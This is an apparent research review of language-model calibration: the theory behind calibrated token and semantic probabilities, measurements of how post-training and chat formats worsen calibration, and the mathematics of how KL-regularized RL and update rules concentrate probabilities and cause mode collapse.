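Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They also proved that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this rate. In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that the rate of made-up facts rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the rate of made-up facts.

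### From tokens to answers

Calibrated token probabilities don't automatically give calibrated answers. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of the first token depends on both the choice of answer and the choice of wording.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, separate the two with a "collapsing function", B, which assigns every possible reply to a question to one of a finite number of classes, such as "Paris", "Rome" and "Berlin". A class's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the replies in it. The model's semantic confidence is the probability of its most likely class. The model is semantically calibrated if that class is right for 70% of the questions on which its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels.

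Their main theorem extends the relabelling argument to these classes. Suppose that on questions where the model is 70% confident, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by about 0.64, then rescaling, brings the confidence down to 60% and lowers the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. The relative probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris" stay the same. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with a separate factor for each level of confidence, lowers its loss.

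This is the same kind of rescaling that Kalai and colleagues used, but with many factors instead of one. Each confidence level now has its own slope, equal to the model's confidence minus its accuracy at that level. Every slope has to be zero, so an error at 60% confidence can no longer cancel an error at 90%.

The theorem leaves open whether training will find these adjustments, since a language model can only change its answers one token at a time. To lower "Paris" from 70% to 60% and raise "Rome" from 30% to 40%, the model must adjust the probabilities of its first token. The probability of starting with "Paris" has to fall by a seventh, and that of starting with "Rome" has to rise by a third. A first word such as "The" may leave the final answer as open as before, in which case its probability should stay the same. To make these changes correctly, the model needs information about how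 likely it is to end up at each answer, and it needs this before it writes the first word.

Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to estimate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct. They prove that a small computation is enough to make the adjustment if the model has access at each step to its current chance of reaching the top answer. It is still an assumption that training will remove every error the model could easily learn to correct, though theorems about simpler settings partly support it.

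### Testing the prediction

The experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, question set and reply style. The models came from four families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions on four sets of open-ended questions:

| Question set | Content |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics problems |
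| OpenMathInstruct-2 | Mostly competition-level mathematics |
| TriviaQA | Trivia |
| SimpleQA | Factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models |

Each prompt began with five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought, in which the model reasons before it answers. For each question, the team drew 50 replies at temperature 1 and grouped them by answer. If the answer was Paris in 35 of the 50 replies, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. In the mathematics sets, a program extracted the final answer from short replies and chains of thought. Another language model extracted answers from full sentences and, for the trivia and factual questions, matched those with the same meaning.

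Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer did about as well as large ones, and more accurate models were not better calibrated. This fits the theory, in which calibration requires a model to predict its own answers but not to answer correctly. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary widely on questions it can't answer correctly.

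The result is also more relevant to behaviour than a test of answer letters, because the probabilities are frequencies of replies the models produced. But a frequency such as 70% for "Paris" came from the model's uncertainty about the question, and the experiment didn't test whether a model could produce a frequency on request.

Chain of thought made base models underconfident on both mathematics sets, so they were no longer well calibrated. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 replies was almost always right, but many of the replies often disagreed with it. If 30 replies reach the correct answer and the other 20 go wrong in different ways, the model's confidence is 60%, even though the most common answer is right nearly every time on questions like this.

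Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's inability to predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Reasoning helps because it can reach answers that the model could not have produced immediately. The difficulty of mathematics alone can't explain the change, because the same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately.

A more direct test used LoRA adapters, small add-on modules that change a model's behaviour by training relatively few extra weights. The team trained adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict each model's own distribution of answers to GSM8K questions without writing out the reasoning. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. Apart from the smallest model, the cases with large prediction errors and poor calibration were all chain-of-thought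 runs. The comparison has only 15 points, from one model family and one question set, but it tests the proposed mechanism as well as its consequences.

Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident, even when they answered directly. With chain of thought, they tended to be underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder mathematics set. These models differ from base models in many ways, so a comparison within one family is more informative. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two fine-tuned versions, one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone and the other with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was markedly miscalibrated, while the other two models were much closer to calibrated.

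This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning still minimizes log loss and DPO does not. However, the evidence comes from only one lineage of a small model. Under the theory, training on another objective removes the reason to expect calibration but need not destroy it. In their 2025 abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the damage to reinforcement-learning methods, while their ICLR 2026 version refers more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures". The Mistral comparison supports distinguishing between those procedures.

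### Where the guarantee stops

All these arguments concern text that resembles the training data. The theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues links calibration on a set of questions to the loss on that same set, but companies pretrain models on much broader data than a single test set such as GSM8K. The researchers therefore assume that pretraining data is varied enough for the model to behave as if it had trained on each test set. They don't expect this to hold for TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, where people's usual answers are often wrong.

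The model's own text can also differ from its training text. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from a passage that somebody else wrote, but in a long reply it has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including any odd ones. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured the effect by comparing a model's average log loss on human text with its average uncertainty about the next token while generating. The two should match if the model's uncertainty is right.

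In base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, uncertainty kept rising over the course of replies of up to 1,024 tokens. Larger models were hardly better on encyclopedia articles and stories. At the rate Cao and colleagues give as an illustration, cutting the error by a factor of ten would take ten billion times as much data. The error on computer code fell faster with scale. So a model can be calibrated when it answers in a few words and still lose calibration during a long passage of reasoning.

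The guarantee also covers only the model's top answer. If the model gives A 70%, confidence calibration doesn't constrain how it divides the remaining 30% among B, C and D. This doesn't matter with two options, but a plan to mix four actions specifies all four probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues think full calibration is too much to expect, because with many classes the model would have to learn too many corrections.

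Log loss rewards telling cases apart as well as calibration, which reduces the problem with averages. In the earlier example, half the dice instructions give A a 90% chance and half give it 50%. A model that always gives A 70% is calibrated, with an average loss of 0.61 nats, but giving 90% and 50% at the right times would lower the loss to 0.51. With enough text of this kind, pretraining would push a model towards carrying out the instructions correctly. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly argue that a model should be calibrated on each set of questions separately if it can easily tell the sets apart.

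Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a broader version of this idea for recurrent neural networks, an older design than that of most current language models. They consider tests of limited size for distinguishing the model's text from the training text, based on a stretch of k tokens. Any test that succeeds can be used to lower the next-token loss. So if a network has minimized its loss for its size, and a slightly larger network would do little better, no such test can distinguish the two kinds of text by more than a chosen margin. One such test could check whether dice instructions lead to the right frequencies.

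However, this theorem's margin is an average over all positions in the text. If only one token in a million is the outcome of a requested random choice, a model could get every such token wrong and still differ from the training text by at most one part in a million on this test. Correcting the 70% model in the dice example would then lower its loss by about 0.0000001 nats per token. The network size that Cao and Vempala prove sufficient grows at least as the fourth power of the required precision, so it would be impractically large for an error this rare. The correction would also help only if the people in the training text had used dice. If they picked numbers in their heads, a lower loss would bring the model closer to their habits, including their preference for 7.

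## Calibration measured before and after post-training

The theory doesn't predict how much calibration a model loses in post-training, so researchers have to measure it. The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training.

### The GPT-4 result

OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, an exam with four-option questions in 57 subjects. For each question, it recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D. It then grouped these probabilities into bins and plotted the share of options in each bin that were correct. For the pretrained model, the points lie almost on the diagonal, and the expected calibration error (ECE) printed on the plot is 0.007. After post-training, the points are clearly off the diagonal and the ECE is 0.074, about ten times as high.

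Counting all four letters keeps the average error down to seven percentage points. Suppose a model is right on 86% of the questions, about GPT-4's score on MMLU, and always puts 100% on the letter it chooses. It is then overconfident by 14 points on those letters. The other three get 0%, but one of them is correct 14% of the time, so each is off by nearly 5 points. The average over all four letters is 7 points, so a model that never showed any doubt would have an ECE of about 0.07, close to GPT-4's after post-training. Its ECE would be 0.14 if researchers counted only its top answer to each question, as many do.

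Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the change in calibration. The pretrained and RLHF versions did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tested.

The comparison covers one benchmark with single-token answers. The second plot is labeled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF. But OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's data and training method, so outsiders can't tell whether the loss of calibration came from reinforcement learning or an earlier stage. Every question had a right answer, so the plots don't show how GPT-4 would behave if asked to choose at random.

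Developers have rarely published such measurements since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports and model cards for nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. They describe this as an illustration and not a complete survey. Because developers report so little, most of the evidence comes from models with downloadable weights, many of them small.

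### Base models and the temperature repair

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on MMLU and several other sets of multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions where Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail. Calibration usually improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included worked examples.

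These results depended on the format, in which the prompt listed the options and the model only had to produce a letter. Without the list, a model could split its probability for the right answer between "Washington" and "George Washington". When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the largest model used this option too rarely, and putting 20 examples in the prompt did not help.

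They also ran a quick experiment on a model that had been through RLHF. It looked very badly calibrated, but sampling temperature largely fixed the problem. Dividing the logits by 2.5 brought the probabilities close to the diagonal on three different evaluations. With two options, for instance, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 95% into

$$\frac{0.95^{0.4}}{0.95^{0.4}+0.05^{0.4}} \approx 0.76$$

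and leaves 50% where it is.

Since the same temperature worked on all three evaluations, RLHF seems to have exaggerated the model's preferences by a similar factor on each. The model must also have kept much of the information about which answers were doubtful. If it had become 95% sure of everything, adjusting the temperature would have failed, because it would have turned every 95% into the same 76%. Kadavath and colleagues also mention a test of gender bias in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

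"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. The adjustment is also of limited use for getting a model to choose at random, because the model can't make it itself and the experiment applied it only to exam answers. Sampling a whole reply at a temperature of 2.5 would make improbable tokens far more common at every step, and the text would probably become incoherent before the model reached its choice.

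### Which stage does the damage?

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed open models through each stage of training. Their conclusion differed from the one many people had drawn from the GPT-4 result, which was that RLHF was to blame for poor calibration.

Zhu and colleagues began with eight Pythia base models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They picked random positions in text from the collection Pythia was pretrained on, had each model predict the next token, and checked whether its top prediction matched. The expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.1 at every size, and the smallest and largest models differed little. When they followed a single Pythia model through pretraining, its calibration error fell early and then stayed low while its accuracy kept rising, which is consistent with the theory.

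On MMLU, the Pythia models did only slightly better than chance. The larger ones were still better calibrated, because they gave lower probabilities to answers they mostly got wrong.

To study the later stages, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on instructions paired with replies. Calibration got worse on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia articles and on MMLU. It declined more with synthetic training data, such as the 52,000 Alpaca examples written by an OpenAI model. Training only a small part of the weights limited the decline. Adding RLHF afterwards did little further harm, so most of the decline in this model came from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers list RLHF as helping to maintain calibration.

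Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, provide more evidence that supervised fine-tuning worsens calibration. They fine-tuned three base models without any reinforcement learning and tested them on translations of MMLU-style exams, one in 29 languages and the other in 42. On the 42-language exam, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE rose from 0.023 to about 0.07 with either of two training sets. Gemma 2 2B's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.185 with one set and to 0.317 with the other.

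Calibration also worsened in languages that were not in the fine-tuning data. In Yoruba, for example, the models' confidence rose while their accuracy stayed the same. This rise in confidence is hard to explain as a side effect of learning, since the models had apparently learned nothing that helped them answer in Yoruba.

Huang and colleagues prevented most of the loss of calibration with label smoothing. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards a probability of 100% for each token in the example reply. Label smoothing mixes that target with an even spread over all the other possible tokens, so training no longer pushes the model towards complete certainty. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the worst of the Gemma results fell from 0.317 to 0.044, with almost no drop in accuracy.

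*Know When You're Wrong* reports the opposite pattern. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas DPO and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO made its confidence less reliable. In the Mistral-7B comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, the DPO version was also the badly calibrated one.

These results are compatible if the effect of supervised fine-tuning depends on the examples and the length of training. Fine-tuning on replies that resemble the test should improve calibration there, because it still minimizes log loss. But instruction datasets mostly don't resemble the test, are small compared with pretraining data, and usually contain one reply per prompt. A model trained on them for several passes can learn to put nearly all its probability on the one reply it saw. The success of label smoothing fits this explanation.

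The starting points may also differ. A calibration error of 0.163 is high for a base model, so the fine-tuning in *Know When You're Wrong* may have corrected miscalibration caused by earlier post-training. Fine-tuning without human feedback can also worsen calibration, so RLHF is not the only possible cause.

### Six open models, with and without the chat format

Instruction-tuned models normally receive prompts in a chat format, which marks what the user wrote and where the assistant's reply begins, while base models receive plain text. Most comparisons change both the training and the format, so the format could cause some of the loss of calibration.

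Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of tuning from the effect of the chat format. They tested six open models from three families on MMLU questions in three conditions: the base version with a plain prompt, the tuned version with the same plain prompt, and the tuned version with the chat format. They measured confidence using the probabilities of the answer letters.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat format | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat format |
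|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% | 74% |

Tuning added an average of 13 percentage points to the calibration error, and the chat format added nearly 3 more. Both increased the error in all six models, although the chat format made almost no difference to Qwen3 4B. The tuned models were more accurate than the base models, so their confidence rose more than their accuracy.

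In each family, tuning worsened calibration more in the smaller model. Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. With the chat format, it answers 58% of the questions correctly and has an ECE of 0.42, the same as if it were completely certain of every answer. The paper describes calculating ECE over all four options, but complete certainty would then give only 0.21. The results fit a calculation that uses only the top answer to each question. On that scale, GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 would be roughly 0.15, somewhat better than the average of 0.22 for these six models with the chat format.

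The test may have had only 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies in the results match a whole number of correct answers out of 285. For instance, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.81%, which is 179 out of 285. With that few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance. Most of the base models may therefore be better calibrated than they look, and the increase from 0.06 to 0.08 in Llama 3.1 70B could be noise. The increases in Qwen3 4B and the two Gemma models are much too large to be noise.

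### Confidence in words

Instruction-tuned models can also state their confidence, and researchers disagree about whether stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation that found it usually is. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence often had about half the calibration error of the token probabilities on TriviaQA and two other question sets.

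The six open models gave a different result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the models' confidence in three ways: as a percentage, as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", and as P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is true or false. In tuned models with the chat format, the average ECE was 0.61 for percentages and 0.29 for P(True), compared with 0.22 for the answer letters. Tuned models did worse than base models with all three methods.

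However, the two studies set different tasks. In the 2023 evaluation, each model rated its own answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, only one of which was correct, so a model that always answered "90%" would have an ECE of 0.65. The high figures therefore mostly show that the models rated whatever answer they were given as too likely to be correct. Base models did this too, with an average ECE of 0.39 for percentages, so post-training made an existing weakness worse.

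Differences between the models may also matter. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were among the strongest models of 2023, whereas five of the six open models have 30 billion parameters or fewer. In any case, stated confidence is not reliably calibrated. Leng, Huang and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that RLHF tends to make models express too much verbal confidence, in addition to sharpening their token probabilities.

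Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed every answer option both in the user's message and, separately, in the assistant's reply, and each time asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, average confidence was 16 points higher for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases, even though the model had not chosen it. Moving the answers to the user's message improved calibration in every model, although Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed when it stated its confidence as a percentage or a phrase.

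### Exceptions

Some models become better calibrated after post-training. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, with the models they were trained from. The researchers asked each TriviaQA question ten times and used the most common answer's share of the ten replies as the model's confidence.

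| Reasoning model | Extra training | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improves calibration, while either stage alone harms it. The evidence for the improvement is weak because it comes from only one model, GLM-4-Z1-32B, which started with unusually poor calibration. Its error after training was still higher than the other three models' errors before training. DeepMath-Zero's accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 20 points, partly because it got stuck repeating itself, so its poorer calibration may have more to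 do with broken answers than with overconfidence. The study used released models and did not control the training data. Still, the GLM result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always leave a model worse calibrated than its base.

The figures from before post-training are also well above zero, which may be partly due to the method. With only ten replies per question, the most common answer's share tends to overstate its true probability. If a model is equally likely to give any of 20 answers, each has a probability of 5%, but the most common one will make up at least 10% of the ten replies, and usually 20% or more. Nakkiran and colleagues, who found base models well calibrated on TriviaQA, drew 50 replies per question.

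Other base models also have sizeable calibration errors. Gemma 3 27B's ECE of 0.10 is probably too high to be due to chance, even on a small test. On the 29-language exam that Huang and colleagues used, with up to ten options per question, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B had errors of 0.150 and 0.143. Fine-tuning reduced Mistral-7B's calibration error slightly, to about 0.13, and raised its accuracy from 24% to as much as 31%. Base models therefore don't always have near-perfect calibration like the GPT-4 base model's.

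*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning models that take images as well as text. The ECE of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model rose from 0.101 to 0.139 on one set of questions and fell from 0.207 to 0.096 on another. These results are weaker evidence for comparing base and tuned models, because LLaVA's developers started from a language model that already had instruction tuning.

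Tuned models also differ greatly from one another in calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on questions from the American medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, they were right 93% of the time. At about the same confidence, GPT-3.5's answers were right only 55% of the time. Judging by its name, the GPT-4 model tested was probably the released version, which OpenAI found to be miscalibrated on MMLU. If so, the same model was nearly calibrated at this level of confidence on a different exam.

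The distribution of a model's answers can differ a great deal between paraphrases of the same question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Mapping from Meaning*, using questions such as who followed Arthur Balfour as British prime minister. One reply to each of six paraphrases gave a better indication of whether the model was right than six replies to a single wording. They measured this with AUROC, which checks whether a model is less certain when it is wrong, not whether its percentages are accurate, so the result doesn't show how much the ECE would change. But if the probabilities depend on the wording, a comparison that uses one prompt may partly reflect how well that prompt suits each version of the model.

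## How post-training concentrates the probabilities

Post-training usually makes a model's probabilities more extreme, partly because of what developers train the model to maximize. In RLHF, they reward replies that a reward model scores highly and penalize the model for moving too far from the starting model. The best trade-off between the two has an exact formula, which shows when training should sharpen the probabilities and when it should leave them unchanged.

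### Reward and a penalty for change

Let a(y) be the base model's probability for a reply y, q(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. (In practice the starting model has often had supervised fine-tuning already, but the mathematics is the same.) Training aims to maximize

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,a)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model, multiplied by β, which sets the strength of the penalty. If β is zero and one reply scores highest, the best policy is to give that reply every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this "distribution collapse" and describes it as a flaw in the standard objective.

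To find the optimum for a positive β, multiply each base probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescale:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into β ln Z − β KL(q‖p\*). Z doesn't depend on q, and KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the unique optimum is q = p\*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof. A companion note, *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026), traces the formula through physics and control theory and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

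Suppose the base model finds two replies equally likely and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. With β = 0.05, the higher-scoring reply becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other, so an even split becomes 88% to 12%. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Probability of the higher-scoring reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a KL coefficient (β) of 0.001 as common. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward one by about 10⁴³.

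If the replies start out unequal, the base model's odds also count:

$$\ln\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)} = \ln\frac{a(A)}{a(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one reply gets a reward of 0.75, and another gets 1.0 but is about 6.7 times rarer in the base model. At the optimum, the common reply is more likely when β is above 0.132, and the rare one is more likely when β is below it. Training can therefore change which reply is most likely, as well as how likely it is.

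### Rewards for familiar text

Now suppose that the reward has two parts, the quality of the reply, u(y), and a bonus for text that the base model finds likely, α ln a(y). Putting both into the formula gives

$$p^*(y) \propto a(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

Among whole replies of equal quality, training raises the base probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which is the same as sampling whole replies at a temperature of 1/(1 + α/β). If α equals β, the power is 2 and the temperature is 0.5. In 2022, Anthropic largely repaired an RLHF model's calibration with a temperature of 2.5, so the model had behaved as if α were 1.5 times β.

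Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that in the extreme case, where the log-probability is the entire reward, the power is 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.05 the power is 21, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into about two million to one.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters create this kind of bonus because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the reply to which a base model gave the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

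This is good evidence that α is positive, but it doesn't show how much sharpening to expect. Zhang and colleagues measured log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so 0.57 can't be used directly in the exponent. Equally correct replies may also differ in quality. If clear writing is both more helpful and more predictable, some of the apparent preference for familiar text is reasonable because the text is also clearer.

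Using language models as judges probably wouldn't remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that model judges prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

### Equal rewards should change nothing

If heads and tails earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both base probabilities by the same factor, which rescaling cancels, so their ratio stays the same at any positive β. In the earlier example where people answer 7 on 30% of requests for a number from 1 to 10, equal rewards would leave 7 at 30%. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that equal rewards also never make a rare answer relatively more common. Their title refers to training that fails to spread probability out, as well as training that concentrates it.

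So the formula alone doesn't explain why tuned models' random choices are so uneven. The forum post *training language models for controlled stochasticity*, for example, reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday.

The rewards may not be quite equal, since a learned reward model need not score seven equally good weekdays identically. If the starting model chose weekdays evenly, a reward 0.16 higher for Wednesday than for the other days would raise its probability to 80% at β = 0.05. This is only a calculation, and testing it would require the reward model's actual scores.

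A familiarity bonus could also turn a mild preference into a strong one. If 7 again starts at 30% and the other nine numbers at 7.8% each, squaring the probabilities and rescaling raises 7 to 62%. Taking the fourth power instead raises it to 96%, close to the 97% that Jang and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. The 30% is invented, so the match proves nothing, but the calculation shows that a human-like bias doesn't need much sharpening to become a near-certainty.

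The bonus can even make one of two equally likely choices more likely than the other, because it applies to whole replies. Suppose a base model chooses A half the time, always in the same words, and chooses B half the time, in ten equally likely wordings. The single A reply has a probability of 50%, and each B reply has 5%. Squaring gives 0.25 for A and 0.0025 for each wording of B, or 0.025 for B in total. After rescaling, A has a probability of 91%.

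GX-Chen and colleagues use the same arithmetic to preserve variety during training. Their method gives each less likely but good enough reply just enough extra reward to cancel the base model's preference. With β = 0.05, each of the other nine numbers would need only about 0.07 more reward than 7 for the optimum to be uniform.

### Confident replies and single right answers

Reward models may also favour replies that sound confident, which would fit the finding by Leng and colleagues that RLHF makes models express too much confidence. But such a preference would not explain biased random choices well, because a model can say "heads" as confidently as "tails". It would mostly discourage replies such as "I can't choose".

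Training on questions with one right answer is a more plausible explanation. In the earlier example, a calibrated model gives A 80% and B 20%, and a correct answer earns one point, so A earns 0.6 more than B on average. The optimum multiplies the base odds of 4 to 1 by e^(0.6/β). Even with a strong penalty of β = 0.5, the probability of A rises to 93% without any bias in the raters or the reward model.

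A network uses the same weights for mathematics problems and coin tosses, so sharpening its probabilities on one could also sharpen them on the other. The formula doesn't capture this effect because it treats every prompt separately. The network might learn to favor one option strongly, even where a mix would be better. Huang and colleagues found something similar in supervised fine-tuning, where confidence rose even in languages missing from the training data. This explanation is plausible but unproved. A direct test would train a base model only on mathematics problems and compare its coin tosses before and after.

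### How a frequent outcome pulls ahead

The formula gives the end point of ideal training, but actual training may go elsewhere. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path it takes when the objective is simply the average reward. They reduce the model to a list of outcomes, each with its own logit, and follow the logits as training raises the average reward, r̄. The logit of outcome i then rises at a rate of

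$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The factor p_i is there because the model learns from its own samples. An outcome that comes up twice as often contributes twice as many updates. Subtracting the rates for two outcomes shows how their ratio changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i(r_i-\bar r) - p_j(r_j-\bar r)$$

Suppose a model answers "heads" 45% of the time, "tails" 35%, and gives an unusable reply the other 20%. Heads and tails each earn a reward of 1 and unusable replies earn 0, so the average reward is 0.8. Both valid answers are 0.2 above average, but the logit for heads rises at 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, while the logit for tails rises at only 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. The gap between them widens even though they earn the same reward, and as it widens, heads receives a larger share of the updates.

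Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, even with equal rewards. Their own equation supports a narrower claim. If every outcome earns the same, r_i equals r̄, and nothing moves. Some outcome has to earn less. The push also weakens as the model improves, because heads and tails are less and less above average as the unusable replies disappear. Solving the equations for this example gives:

| Unusable replies remaining | Heads as a share of usable replies |
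|---|---|
| 20% | 56% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 80% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

Each tenfold reduction in unusable replies takes roughly ten times as much training, so the collapse does happen in this example, but slowly. Practical algorithms rescale their updates, which could make the collapse faster or slower.

The team tested the effect on a grid with two end points of equal value, with 35 paths leading to A and 7 to B. If all the paths were equally likely, A would come up 83% of the time. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO reached both end points early in training but ended up choosing A almost every time, even with an added incentive to explore. The final imbalance was much greater than the number of paths can explain.

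Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome to cancel the advantage of common outcomes. In theory, the probabilities then become proportional to the rewards. Equal rewards for heads and tails would produce an even split, and rewards in a ratio of 2 to 1 would produce a split of two-thirds to one-third. In the grid, both end points remained common. The team also trained Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with many valid solutions. On one set, which asked for causal graphs that fit some observations, samples covered 16% of the valid solutions with GRPO and 44% with the correction. The comparison leaves out the model before training, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed.

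The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also argues that the update rule may contribute to mode collapse, and describes an alternative that provides only a finite amount of reinforcement.

When training penalizes a model for moving away from the base model, the optimum keeps heads and tails in their original ratio, so the penalty counteracts any drift from that ratio, although Sinha and colleagues say it merely opposes the collapse. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports a simulation with 100 possible actions and two separate regions of equal reward, in which GRPO kept both regions whenever the penalty was above zero.

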